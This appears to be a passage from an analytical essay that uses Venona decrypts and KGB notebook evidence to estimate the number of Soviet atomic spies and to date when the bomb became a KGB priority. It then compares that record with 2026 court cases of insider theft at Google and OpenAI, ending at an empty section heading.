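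The KGB notes mention two more unidentified people. One is John Veymut, a secret Communist and physicist linked with the University of California who worked on ENORMOZ and had the cover name EVANS. His surname is spelled three ways in the notes and, according to the index, could be a garbled "Weymouth". The other, VERNON, was an agent in Britain who appears in the ENORMOZ notes for 1942. The index gives no further details, so VERNON may have had little to do with the bomb.

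Other people are named in the records but have no proven role. In December 1942 the San Francisco station suggested a geneticist at the University of California called Marshak, who knew Oppenheimer and had professional ties to Ernest Lawrence's laboratory. According to the notes in the Wilson Center translation, the station thought him devoted and honest, and the Centre replied in January 1943 that it was interested. This is evidence of the KGB's early interest in Berkeley, but not of anything Marshak did.

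Researchers can still identify more of the unknown sources. The Wilson Center index, as revised in 2014, described the agent RELATIVE only as an unidentified brother of GODSEND. Five years later, Klehr and Haynes identified the brothers as the Seborers. The official count of unidentified cover names may also be too high, because KVANT's supposed identification in 1979 was never added to NSA's translation. Benson suspected that analysts had made other tentative identifications during their final effort, from 1978 to 1980, without officially recording them.

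### The wider totals

Atomic spies were a small part of a much larger Soviet effort. NSA kept its master list of cover names in three volumes known as the Black Books, where real names were added by hand as they were identified. Howard Vincent, who wrote an earlier study of Venona, counted 221 identified and 322 unidentified cover names in the New York KGB traffic. Neither number is a count of spies, because both include Soviet officers, the identified names include public figures who were under no suspicion, and one person could have two or three cover names over time.

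Most of the unidentified American cover names appear three times or fewer, which makes them hard to identify. For example, the three readable telegrams that mention KVANT contain enough detail to suggest he was Pontecorvo, but not enough to rule that out.

Benson tried to turn the cover names into a number of American agents of all kinds. He counted these people behind the identified names:

| Service and station | Americans secretly working for it |
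|---|---|
| KGB, New York | 103 |
| KGB, San Francisco | 7 |
| KGB, Washington | 2 |
| GRU, New York | 7 |
| GRU, Washington | 0 |
| Naval GRU, Washington | 3, plus at least 3 who appear only under their real names |

That makes 125. He then added about 20 apparent KGB agents who also appear only under their real names, and another 100 for the unidentified cover names, which gives his often-quoted total of about 245.

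Benson makes clear that the last 100 is a guess. One way to test it is to assume that unidentified cover names belonged to American agents as often as identified ones did. In New York, 103 of the 221 identified names (47%) belonged to American agents, and 47% of the 322 unidentified names is about 150. But some of the 322 must be second names for people already counted, and Benson believed that a significant minority belonged to Russians. His 100 is therefore reasonable and perhaps cautious. The notebooks have since supplied real names for more than 60 cover names that the Venona analysts could not identify, though some of these, such as EL and BIR, belong to the same person.

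Benson's total of 245 counts only Americans who appear in the readable traffic. He thought London alone would add at least 150 cover names. Hall, Greenglass, McNutt and Podolsky are the only Americans whom the cables show giving the KGB atomic information, and they make up less than 2% of the total.

### A capture-recapture estimate

Biologists have a method for counting fish in a lake without draining it. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and see how many of the fish in it have marks. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, then the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. With *n*₁ fish in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimated total is

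*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The cables and the KGB notes can serve as two catches of atomic sources. Seven people in the table appear in the cables: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Norwood, McNutt, Podolsky and Hiskey. Nine appear in the notes, namely those seven plus Seborer and Broda. All seven from the cables are also in the notes, so *m* is 7:

*N* ≈ 7 × 9 / 7 = 9

This calculation is only an illustration. Taken literally, it means that the notes contain every source, which is wrong because May and Koval are in neither list and would raise the total to eleven.

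The most important reason is that the two lists are not independent. The method assumes that being in one list makes a person no more likely to be in the other, but both lists come from the same KGB correspondence, and a busy agent would leave traces in both. Suppose the KGB had 20 sources. Ten were busy and had a 90% chance of appearing in each list, and ten were quiet and had a 10% chance. Each list would contain about 10 people, and about 8.2 would be in both. The formula would give 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12 sources instead of 20.

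The overlap also partly reflects how researchers identified people. They identified McNutt, Podolsky and Hiskey from the notes. A source who appears in the cables but not in the notes is likely to remain an unexplained cover name, and so drops out of the calculation. VOLOK may be one. If he did supply information, *n*₁ becomes 8 and the estimate rises to 8 × 9 / 7, or about 10. Counting the man with the uranium figure in San Francisco as well would raise it to nearly 12. Two doubtful cases can change the estimate this much because there is so little data.

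Even if the lists were independent, seven matches out of seven would not prove that the notes are complete. If the notes covered only 65% of the KGB's sources, all seven people from the cables would still appear in them about 5% of the time (0.65⁷). The KGB would then have had about 14 sources, nine of them in the notes.

The estimate of nine applies only to the KGB. The method covers only agents who had some chance of appearing in the lists, and a GRU agent who was never transferred to the KGB had very little chance of appearing in either one.

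A fairer test uses the four people in the table who were identified without help from the cables or Vassiliev: May, Koval, Norwood and Seborer. Vassiliev's notes include two of them, Norwood and Seborer. If the notes also include half of all atomic sources, the nine sources in them imply a total of 18. But Mitrokhin, who exposed Norwood, was also copying from KGB files, so she is not an entirely independent check. Without her, the notes include one of three, and the estimate rises to 27. The estimate depends too much on one person to establish the total, but it does suggest that eleven is too low.

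The KGB's internal papers give a better idea of where the unidentified sources might be. The New York station claimed five atomic agents in March 1945, and all five have since been identified. The station was under pressure to show results and had no reason to leave anyone out, so it probably had no other productive atomic agent then. Unknown sources are more plausible on the West Coast before 1944, and in the four years before the Soviet test, for which Vassiliev saw no volume of the ENORMOZ file. The GRU is the largest gap, because no comparable list of its agents is public. A total of 12 to 20 sources would fit this evidence, but there is no firm upper limit.

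## When the bomb became a priority: comparing the evidence

The known sources began helping Soviet intelligence at various dates between August 1941 and 1945. If the effort escalated over those years, that could mean any of five things:

- Notice: Soviet intelligence learned that other countries were working on a bomb.
- Tasking: headquarters told a station to find out about it.
- Formal priority: an order or plan ranked the bomb above other targets.
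- Access: someone who could see secret work on the bomb began to help.
- Yield: useful information reached Moscow.

These events can happen in almost any order, and years apart. A station can have orders for years without finding a source, or a volunteer can turn up before anyone has thought to look for one. For each event, the table gives the earliest date from each kind of evidence.

| Meaning | Decrypted cables | Notes from the KGB file | Soviet state papers | Confessions and investigations |
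|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | August 1941 (GRU, London); June 1943 (KGB, New York) | November 1941 | By September 1942 | 1942 in Fuchs's confession; 1941 in British files |
| Tasking | February 1945 | By mid-December 1941 (London); April 1942 (New York) | Spring 1943, from Kurchatov | November 1944, in questions for Greenglass |
| Formal priority | None legible | August 1943, within technical intelligence | August 1945 | None |
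| Access | August 1941 (Fuchs in Britain); February 1944 (America) | August 1941 (Fuchs, for the GRU); December 1942 (ERIC) | By November 1942 | Same as notice |
| Yield | June 1943 (KVANT); June 1944 (documents from Fuchs and FOGEL) | End of 1941, by Fitin's later account; January 1943 (ERIC) | By November 1942 | Same as notice |

The evidence agrees most closely on when the Soviets first took notice of the bomb, which was in 1941. The last column repeats one date because Fuchs's confession gives a single start date, 1942, for his spying. The Independent, however, reported that released British files show him active as an agent in 1941. NOVA Online's *Secrets, Lies, and Atomic Spies* says only that he began spying soon after joining the British project in 1941.

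The cables and the KGB notes differ most on when Moscow first told its officers to seek atomic secrets. The date in the cables is more than three years later than the date in the notes. A historian who had only the New York cables would also get the order of events wrong. KVANT's method of separating uranium went to Moscow in June 1943, twenty months before the first legible instruction, so the KGB would seem to have received atomic secrets before asking for them.

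Both dates for formal priority are right, because the plan of August 1943 covered the officers in charge of technical intelligence in two countries, while the order of August 1945 created a committee under Beria that could draw on the whole Soviet economy. The earlier date looks secure because the plan is on page 93 of the file Vassiliev copied, between a letter of May 1943 and a report of that October. Fitin's memorandum with the same date is among papers from 1944, but the date of the plan doesn't depend on the memorandum.

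The evidence on what the early espionage produced is harder to reconcile. In August 1945 Fitin wrote that the first atomic papers, including top secret British documents, had come from John Cairncross at the end of 1941. But on 17 December 1941 London had reported that Cairncross could not find out why Urey had visited. Both could be true, since Cairncross could have copied committee papers without knowing the purpose of that visit. Kurchatov was also assessing stolen material by November 1942, before ERIC's first report reached Moscow, so an earlier British source must have existed. It could have been Cairncross, Fuchs or both. If Fitin was right, Cairncross belongs among the known sources, which brings the total to at least twelve.

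Noticing the reports of 1941 also did not necessarily mean believing them. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Beria suspected that they were a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into expensive and useless research. This suspicion may help explain why the Centre's seven questions came more than four months after New York's first report, although it had asked London to check that report within weeks.

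### Why the cables seem to start in June 1943

The earliest KGB telegram about the bomb that anyone has read was sent from New York on 21 June 1943. Analysts could read almost nothing sent on this route before May of that year. They translated only 27 telegrams from before then, compared with 109 from May and June. The first atomic telegram was therefore sent about seven weeks after the route became readable.

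The only readable telegram from 1941 shows how limited the earlier view was. Haynes (2010), in *New York KGB Station – Moscow Center Cables, 1941-42*, prints all that survives of it, a reference to a meeting on 12 November at the apartment of someone called BERG. Another 234 code groups are missing. Eight days later, LUKA, the officer who signed it, sent Moscow the rumour about Urey's explosive, but that telegram has never been decrypted.

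Three of the 205 translated telegrams from 1943 are atomic, or about one in 68. If the KGB had been sending atomic telegrams at that rate all along, a rough calculation suggests that someone who began reading in May 1943 would meet the first one in about the middle of June. The match with the actual date is partly built in, because the rate comes from the same three telegrams. The chance of finding none among the 27 earlier translations would have been about two in three, and nearly one in four even at the higher rate of 1944.

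The traffic became readable in June 1943, but the cables are no evidence that the espionage effort began then. When the first translations came out in 1995, The Moscow Times' *US Unveils 40s Soviet Spy Messages* reported that the Soviet services had fielded more than 200 spies "as early as 1943" in the hope of matching the American bomb. But 1943 is the start of the period whose cables codebreakers could read well, and the number appears to cover Soviet spies of every kind.

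The same problem is worse in Moscow's telegrams to New York. Their apparent burst of atomic instructions in early 1945 may reflect how few earlier telegrams can be read. Analysts translated 68 of the Centre's telegrams to New York from 1945, but only 24 from the previous three years. Five of the 68 concern the bomb, including four from February to April, and none of the 24 do. If the bomb had taken up the same share of telegrams in both periods, there would still have been about a 16% chance of finding none about it among the 24.

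The KGB notes include one message about the bomb from the Centre to New York in 1942, three in 1943 and about eight in 1944, so these messages did not begin in spring 1945. That spring may still have been a busy time, because the notes and the cables together contain at least seven such messages from February to April.

### Did atomic traffic grow from 1943 to 1944?

Analysts translated three atomic telegrams from New York to Moscow in 1943 and 22 in 1944. Part of that sevenfold rise reflects the codebreakers' success. To correct for it, one can take the atomic share of the translated telegrams and apply it to all the telegrams sent:

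estimated atomic telegrams sent = (atomic translations / all translations) × telegrams sent

For 1943 this gives 3/205 × 1,356, or about 20. The 95% intervals in the next table give the values that would fit the count reasonably well if analysts had read a random sample.

| Year | Atomic translations | Share of translations (95% interval) | Estimated atomic telegrams sent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
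| 1943 | 3 of 205 | 1.5% (0.5–4.2%) | 20 (7–57) |
| 1944 | 22 of 418 | 5.3% (3.5–7.8%) | 45 (30–67) |
| 1945 | 3 of 51 | 5.9% (2.0–15.9%) | 71 (24–191) |

After correction, the sevenfold rise is little more than a doubling, and the intervals for 1943 and 1944 overlap. The apparent collapse in 1945 also disappears, though the interval for that year is so wide that the estimate is almost worthless. The 1943 figure is unstable too. Estimating the well-read months of May to July separately from the rest of the year raises it from 20 to about 30, because the estimate for the other nine months, which are mostly unread, then rests on one atomic telegram from August.

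New York sent fewer telegrams in 1944 than in 1943, so the atomic share grew faster than the number. The share is probably the better guide to priority, but it depends heavily on what one counts as atomic. The last column of this table gives the chance that 1943 would have had so few of the atomic telegrams if they had fallen at random among the translations from both years:

| What counts as an atomic telegram | 1943 | 1944 | Chance of so few in 1943 |
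|---|---|---|---|
| Anything about the effort or its people | 3 | 22 | 1.5% |
| The same, counting each numbered part separately | 5 | 23 | 6% |
| As in the first row, without cover-name lists, Gold's affairs and the search for leads | 3 | 16 | 8% |
| Only telegrams in which the word ENORMOZ is legible | 2 | 9 | 24% |

The first row gives the strongest case for growth. The chance was under 1% in the earlier calculation, which treated the 1944 share as exact, and rises to 1.5% after allowing for luck in both years. But the second row may be a fairer comparison. Benson counted telegrams by their external numbers, and KVANT's long report was sent under three of them, so it probably accounts for three of the 205 translations.

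Even these figures overstate the certainty of the comparison, because they treat every telegram as a separate piece of evidence. All three telegrams from 1943 concern KVANT, and most of those from 1944 concern Fuchs, FOGEL, Hall or the Greenglasses. Counting by source gives one in 1943 and four in 1944. Atomic business probably did take up more of New York's traffic in 1944, but the cables can't show whether it grew by half or fivefold, or in which month it began to grow.

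### Demand, opportunity and reorganisation

If the growth was real, Moscow may have been pushing harder, or the station may simply have had better luck. Of the 22 atomic telegrams from 1944, eight are mainly about Fuchs, four about the Greenglasses and two about Hall, if the December list of scientists was his. Without those 14, the atomic share that year would have been 8 of 418, or 1.9%, close to the 1.5% of the year before.

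The New York station had not placed any of these people in their positions. Fuchs came with the British mission, the US Army posted Greenglass to Los Alamos, and Hall looked for a Soviet contact himself. FOGEL was the only productive agent the station had found through its own network, and his access was limited.

In New York, the Centre's demand for atomic intelligence came before the results, which did not come from the targets it chose in 1943. In July of that year it told New York to get KVANT a job on the project. In October it wanted someone placed at the University of Chicago, where Hiskey was moving, and in November it proposed sending HURON to him. All three messages went out before Fuchs reached America. KVANT proved unreliable, and HURON never became an atomic source. The pursuit of Hiskey had begun in the spring of 1942, but in July 1945 the KGB's contact in the Communist Party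 admitted that he still could not get anyone to Hiskey.

London offers the best evidence that demand from Moscow mattered, because the station pursued a source it already knew about only after Moscow pressed. It had sent Moscow a profile of ERIC on 19 December 1941, when he was about to move to the Cambridge laboratory. Nothing in the notes suggests that anyone acted on the profile for a year. On 28 November 1942 the Centre sent its urgent order for material on uranium. Within a month London was proposing to recruit ERIC, and on 24 January 1943 an officer met him. ERIC had written his first report without being asked, however, so the KGB did not get his material solely because of the order.

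Reorganisation also had some effect, part of which is an illusion created by the ciphers. Fuchs had been spying for the GRU since August 1941. A GRU report of 21 January 1944, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, says that he had supplied calculations on fission and the making of a uranium bomb, and his material had earned a high rating. The KGB then took him over. If the GRU had kept him, any telegrams about him would have been among the roughly 600 that its New York station sent in 1944 and 1945. According to Benson, nobody has read any of them. Fuchs's eight telegrams therefore look like new activity partly because he moved from an unreadable cipher to a readable one. Without them the totals are 3 and 14, a difference that chance would produce about 13% of the time.

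Changes at the New York station may also have increased the number of atomic telegrams. An NSA monograph describes a new station chief and other major changes in the KGB's American work in 1944. The Centre also told Kvasnikov's technical section to operate as a station within the station. Apresyan signed most of the atomic telegrams in the summer, but Kvasnikov signed many of them from late October. A section that could cable Moscow itself may well have sent separate telegrams where the station chief would have added a paragraph to one of his. Ten of the year's 22 atomic telegrams date from its last three months, but Hall and the Greenglasses also started working for the KGB in that period, so there is no way to separate the effect of the reorganization from that of the new sources.

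I don't think historians have to choose between demand and opportunity to explain the timing of Soviet atomic espionage. The evidence favours the view that the KGB was ready to use Fuchs and Hall because Moscow wanted atomic intelligence, but had them in 1944 largely by chance.

### What the Centre's complaints show

The Centre complained about New York's atomic work in August 1943, August 1944, November 1944 and August 1945. When a stranger left a secret document at the consulate, New York mentioned it only in a few lines in a list of enclosures, and on 28 August 1944 the Centre called this indifference "quite shocking". Over the same two years the station's results improved from KVANT's equations to the design of the bomb. The complaints continued despite this improvement, so Moscow's demands probably rose at least as fast as the results.

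The New York station's letter of 19 March 1945 is better evidence than Fitin's reprimands, which are open to the objection that headquarters always complain. A file full of reprimands would also show Fitin's own superiors that he was doing his job. In the letter, New York admitted that its atomic material fell short of what it was getting on aviation and radar. It had little to gain from admitting this, although the letter put some of the blame on the party contact who had failed to reach Hiskey.

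Moscow was slower to provide the means. Its slow replies about KVANT in 1943 were an early example. In March 1945 the New York station was still waiting for results from a trip to Chicago that it had paid 200 dollars for the year before, and there were no technical officers in the western United States.

The KGB did make one ambitious plan before Hiroshima. It hoped to use the Soviet Academy of Sciences' 220th anniversary celebrations in June 1945, including the excursions and entertainments, to get to know Lawrence, Fermi and the physicist Arthur Compton. It gave the job to Semyonov, who had worked in New York. But Churchill stopped eight British scientists from going, and according to the notes none of the invited Americans got permission either. The KGB took this as further proof of how much the bomb mattered to the British and American governments.

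The plans in the notes include substantial numbers of staff only after Hiroshima. Colonel Vasilevsky's plan that autumn called for two officers each in San Francisco, Canada and France, and five in Germany. It also proposed sending 15 young Soviet scientists to study abroad and work for the KGB on atomic questions. Interest spread to raw materials too. The Black Vault's *The VENONA Documents, November 1945*, a copy of NSA's index, lists a telegram about getting information on uranium deposits in Sweden through someone called GRISLA.

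### How others date the turn

Benson thought it likely that the KGB had been working against American atomic research since at least 1942, and attributed the lack of cables about it to the small number of readable messages from that year. He was right, and he reached this conclusion without the KGB file. Two KGB officials, Ovakimyan and Graur, wrote in February 1944 that the effort had begun at the end of 1941. A third, Fitin, wrote in August 1945 that active work in the United States had begun in 1942. The two dates are consistent if the first refers to the early reports and the second to the attempt to find agents.

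The case that the bomb became a priority later depends on what Soviet leaders did with the information. Cook's account of Beria's suspicions is a reason not to treat the first report as the start of a serious effort. According to a History News Network article, the historian Amy Knight went further in 2009, arguing that Stalin's regime could not use even valuable secrets to make rational decisions. The article calls her claim debatable for political intelligence but wrong for military technology, and gives the bomb as its main example.

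The atomic record offers some support to both sides. Vasilevsky's 3,000 pages were barely used, as Knight would expect. But Kurchatov changed his mind about how to separate isotopes after reading stolen papers in 1943, which was a very rational use of intelligence. August 1945 is a good date for when the bomb became a priority of the Soviet government, mainly because the state then committed money, labour and a senior minister to it. That date is too late for the KGB's technical officers, who had already had their orders for two years.

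### How well the priorities can be recovered

Dates are the most reliable part of this record. An official might exaggerate an agent's value, but he had less reason to misdate a working order, and some of the dates can be checked against other archives. For example, Kurchatov's first assessment of the intelligence is dated in the state papers to the day before the urgent order to London that appears in Vassiliev's notes, so the two were very likely connected.

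The bomb's rank among KGB priorities is much harder to establish. A file on ENORMOZ leaves out the KGB's other work, so someone who read only that file would overestimate the bomb's importance. Even the plan of August 1943 ranks the bomb only among technical targets, not against the work the station chief considered most urgent.

The cables have the opposite fault. They cover all of New York's business, and 396 of the 418 translated telegrams from 1944 are about subjects other than the bomb. But officers used the telegraph for matters that needed a quick answer, so the number of telegrams about an operation partly reflects how much trouble it was causing. In June 1945 London reported in a single message that it had obtained 20 new reports through TINA, while Fuchs's failure to appear at a street corner could occupy the New York station for weeks.

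The officials' summaries need the most caution. In August 1945, Fitin described to Merkulov a network that included BIR, whom the KGB had been unable to contact. Claims like this show what Fitin wanted Merkulov to believe, but they would be badly misleading as a measure of Soviet access.

All of this evidence concerns the KGB. The GRU ran Fuchs for more than two years before the KGB took him over, and it also ran Koval and May, but its files are closed. It may have made the bomb a priority earlier than the KGB did, or it may never have done so formally. The August 1943 date therefore applies only to the KGB, and it rests on a single sentence that one man copied from a plan.

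Historians can date the KGB's first notice of the bomb and its first order about it to within a few weeks. They can be fairly confident about when the bomb became the KGB's top technical target. They still don't know how it ranked against other kinds of intelligence before Hiroshima, and more atomic telegrams would not help much. A general plan for the New York station from 1943 or 1944 that ranked its political, military and technical targets would be far better evidence.

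## What the record supports about the targeting of AI developers today

No intelligence service's order to steal secrets from an AI company has become public. The public evidence comes from the companies and their governments, much as the evidence on atomic spying did in the late 1940s. As of early December 2026, the best of it comes from two American court cases. In one, a former Google engineer has been convicted of theft, but the judge found too little evidence that he meant to help a foreign government. In the other, a former OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors called a flight risk has not yet been tried.

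### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential files between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. By June 2022 he was discussing a senior job at a young Chinese technology company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, about 22 months after the thefts began.

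In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. An FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

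The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage because he saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In the judge's view, Ding had developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Ding is appealing against what remains of the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

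The American government imposed the sanctions in that headline on 19 October 2026. They apply to Ding's company, to an investment firm called MiraclePlus, and to three related entities. The sanctions do not by themselves show Chinese state involvement, because the law behind them covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from serious theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government is involved. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the judge overturned that part of the verdict. Anyone counting cases by headline could count this one theft several times, each time as state espionage.

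### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room, where people often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September 2026, about two days after it was installed, and he was arrested on 9 October. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which prosecutors can prove without showing that he worked for a state.

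Prosecutors have nevertheless described extensive Saudi connections. According to an Associated Press report, carried as ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to a new AI venture in the kingdom. Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. The day after his arrest, his wife and son flew out on tickets a Saudi military official had paid for. His lawyers answered that he had booked a family trip for his paternity leave well before the alleged bugging, and that he was about to have his American citizenship interview. At that point prosecutors had not said what he wanted the recordings for.

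In November they added that he had uploaded files and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). A court later released him on a $1 million bond, and on 25 November prosecutors asked to have him returned to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a magistrate judge had cited a Saudi government offer to pay a "possibly limitless" sum.

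This is stronger evidence of a state connection than anything the judge found in Ding's case, but it has not been tested at trial. A government might help a citizen in trouble abroad without having sent him to spy, and trying to hire an engineer is different from asking him to steal. If the allegations are true, it is still unclear whether someone in Saudi Arabia asked for the recordings or Alfozan made them hoping someone would want them. The KGB had both kinds of source. It spent years trying to reach Clarence Hiskey, while Theodore Hall volunteered.

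### What each kind of evidence could reveal

A theft reaches a criminal court only if someone notices it, reports it and links it to a person the authorities can arrest, and if prosecutors have evidence they are willing to show a jury. Court cases are therefore best at revealing employees who live in the country they steal from, and would reveal very little about an intruder working from abroad. Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring and how to describe them. Ding's jury accepted the prosecutors' description but the judge did not, which is a good reason to wait for Alfozan's case to end before counting it as state espionage.

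The companies see more than prosecutors do. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that Google detected Ding's theft and reported it. OpenAI found the recorder, and has said that it was sophisticated and that Alfozan planned to place others. But a company can report only what it notices, and it has commercial reasons to keep quiet about some of that, since a break-in may alarm customers and investors. A company can much more easily announce a theft by a named culprit already under arrest than one it discovered a year late and cannot explain.

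Large-scale copying of model outputs, or "distillation", is a separate activity in which a developer trains its own model on answers from someone else's. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies may be able to detect a larger share of this copying than of any other kind, because every answer comes from a service they run. It is difficult to tell a copier from a heavy user, and a commercial rival from a government. Even a million copied answers wouldn't show whether anyone had stolen unpublished research, so a count of them can't be added to a count of spies.

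Government statements might draw on the best evidence, including intercepted messages, but the public cannot check them. When announcing the OpenAI case, FBI director Kash Patel said the bureau regards protecting American AI as "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". This is weak evidence of how highly a foreign service ranks AI, because a defender can worry about a target that an attacker has neglected. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. They may well be right, although witnesses at such a hearing have little reason to play down the threat.

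*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, a security firm, as saying that foreign spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider has a commercial interest in people believing this. OpenAI and Anthropic's hiring from US intelligence is better evidence because they are spending money on it, but it shows only that they think the danger is serious enough to pay for protection.

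| Evidence | Who chooses to publish it | What it is most likely to reveal | Share of real activity it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | Prosecutors | Insiders within reach of arrest | Unknown, probably small |
| Company reports of theft or intrusion | The victim | Incidents the company noticed and can explain | Unknown |
| Reports of copied outputs | The company or its government | Heavy use of a public service | Perhaps large, but only for this activity |
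| Government warnings | Officials | Official concern | Cannot be judged from outside |

Historians can estimate what share of the Venona telegrams analysts read, but nobody has a comparable figure for any row of this table.

### What two cases could mean

Suppose that Ding and Alfozan both stole secrets, for whatever reason, and that theirs are the only two insider thefts from American AI developers to have become public. If there have been *N* thefts and each had a chance *p* of becoming public by now, the expected number of public cases is *N* × *p*. Two public cases therefore suggest a total of about 2/*p* thefts.

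The chance *p* can be small even if no single step is very unlikely. If a company notices half of all thefts and reports half of those, and prosecutors bring charges in 40% of the reported cases, then *p* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Best estimate of the total | Totals that fit reasonably well (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2–11 |
| 20% | 10 | 2–33 |
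| 11% | 18 | 3–62 |
| 5% | 40 | 6–141 |
| 1% | 200 | 25–719 |

The same two cases are consistent with a total of four thefts or two hundred. Even if *p* were known to be exactly 11%, they could not distinguish three thefts from sixty. More cases would narrow the interval in each row but would not help in choosing between rows, which requires independent knowledge of *p*.

The 11% is the share of known sources inside the atomic project whom the public knew about by the Soviet test of August 1949. Nine people are known to have passed on material from inside the project, all starting before the test, but only Allan Nunn May had been publicly identified by then. The true share was lower if there were sources nobody has found. The figure is a useful warning but a poor estimate for AI, since it comes from a single case with different spies and different defences.

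Thefts also differ in how easy they are to catch. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If four careless thieves each had a 50% chance of exposure, two would be exposed on average. Adding fifty careful thieves with a 1% chance each would raise that average only to 2.5, so the public record would look almost the same with 54 thieves as with four.

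Neither of these two cases includes a proven theft for a state. This is not very reassuring either, because if there had been 25 state-directed thefts, each with an 11% chance of exposure, there would still be about a 5% chance that none had come to light.

### What carries over from the atomic record

The arithmetic shows only that a short list of cases is weak evidence when nobody knows what share of all cases it covers. The date of the first public disclosure can also be a poor guide to when spying began. The public first learned of an atomic spy in early 1946, about four and a half years after Klaus Fuchs began helping the GRU. Bhutia, in *Espionage Comes For AI*, suggests that the OpenAI affair may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI company, and expects more. More cases seem likely, but calling this one the first confirmed case is premature, because no court has ruled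 on the allegations and Ding's proven theft began more than four years earlier. Neither case shows when any government first sought AI secrets.

Results are also a poor guide to the date of the orders. The KGB's New York station had orders about the bomb almost two years before it had a productive source inside the project. A foreign service could similarly have been trying to reach an AI developer for two years without success. The developer would have no loss to discover, and outsiders would see no theft or arrest. Likewise, if a major theft came to light in 2027, that would not show that the effort began that year or that a new order lay behind it.

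The known cases give only a minimum count in both periods, and the evidence behind them differs. The known atomic sources are people whom cables, files or confessions connect to a Soviet service. The known AI cases are one convicted thief, whose alleged link to a state the court rejected, and one defendant. Counting both as foreign spies would be like counting every cover name in Venona as an agent.

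The Soviet effort involved at least nine insiders, but this is no reason to expect nine at a modern company, or nine per country. It was one campaign by one state, which had many sympathisers among Western scientists and was an ally for most of the period. It is also famous because it succeeded, so using it to estimate the usual scale of espionage will tend to produce too high a figure.

### The argument over the precedent

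It is easy to argue from this history that AI developers are already heavily penetrated by spies. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and isolated sites, and Soviet intelligence still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. AI companies are private businesses that hire from all over the world, and their work may matter as much to governments as the bomb did. It is hard to see how a software company could keep spies out when the Army could not keep them out of Los Alamos.

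Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, raises a similar fear based on present-day security. In July 2026 a security startup called Hacktron broke into OpenAI. Harjas reasons that if a startup can do this in hours, a capable state could easily steal the company's secrets, and that American developers should stop pushing the frontier until they can withstand such an attack. The break-in is good evidence that one company was vulnerable on one occasion, but it was a demonstration by friendly outsiders, so it can't show that a hostile state has tried. To conclude that one has, Harjas needs the further premise that a state with the means and a strong motive would have made the attempt. This premise is plausible, and it probably supports the belief in heavy targeting more than any public incident does.

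Gibbons (2026), however, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and notes that analysts have also compared AI to electricity and the Industrial Revolution. If AI resembles the bomb, one would expect espionage by a state service against a few secret sites, whereas if it is more like electricity, one would expect a great deal of ordinary commercial copying by many firms, for money, with governments as customers or sponsors. Ding's case fits the second picture better. The Next Web concluded that prosecutors "proved a theft and did not prove a state", which left a serious but ordinary crime.

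Both sides can read too much into that ruling. A judge's finding that the evidence cannot support a conviction does not show that the state was uninvolved. Theodore Hall would have looked innocent in court in 1951, because the American government would not produce the telegram that named him. But the possibility of hidden evidence is not evidence of guilt, and it would be wrong to assume that every acquitted defendant was a spy.

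The atomic precedent shows that a well-guarded project can lose its central secrets while the public record stays almost empty, so a lack of public evidence about AI developers is little reassurance. The precedent does not show that they are losing such secrets now, because the record would also be almost empty if there were very little espionage.

### Where the comparison breaks down

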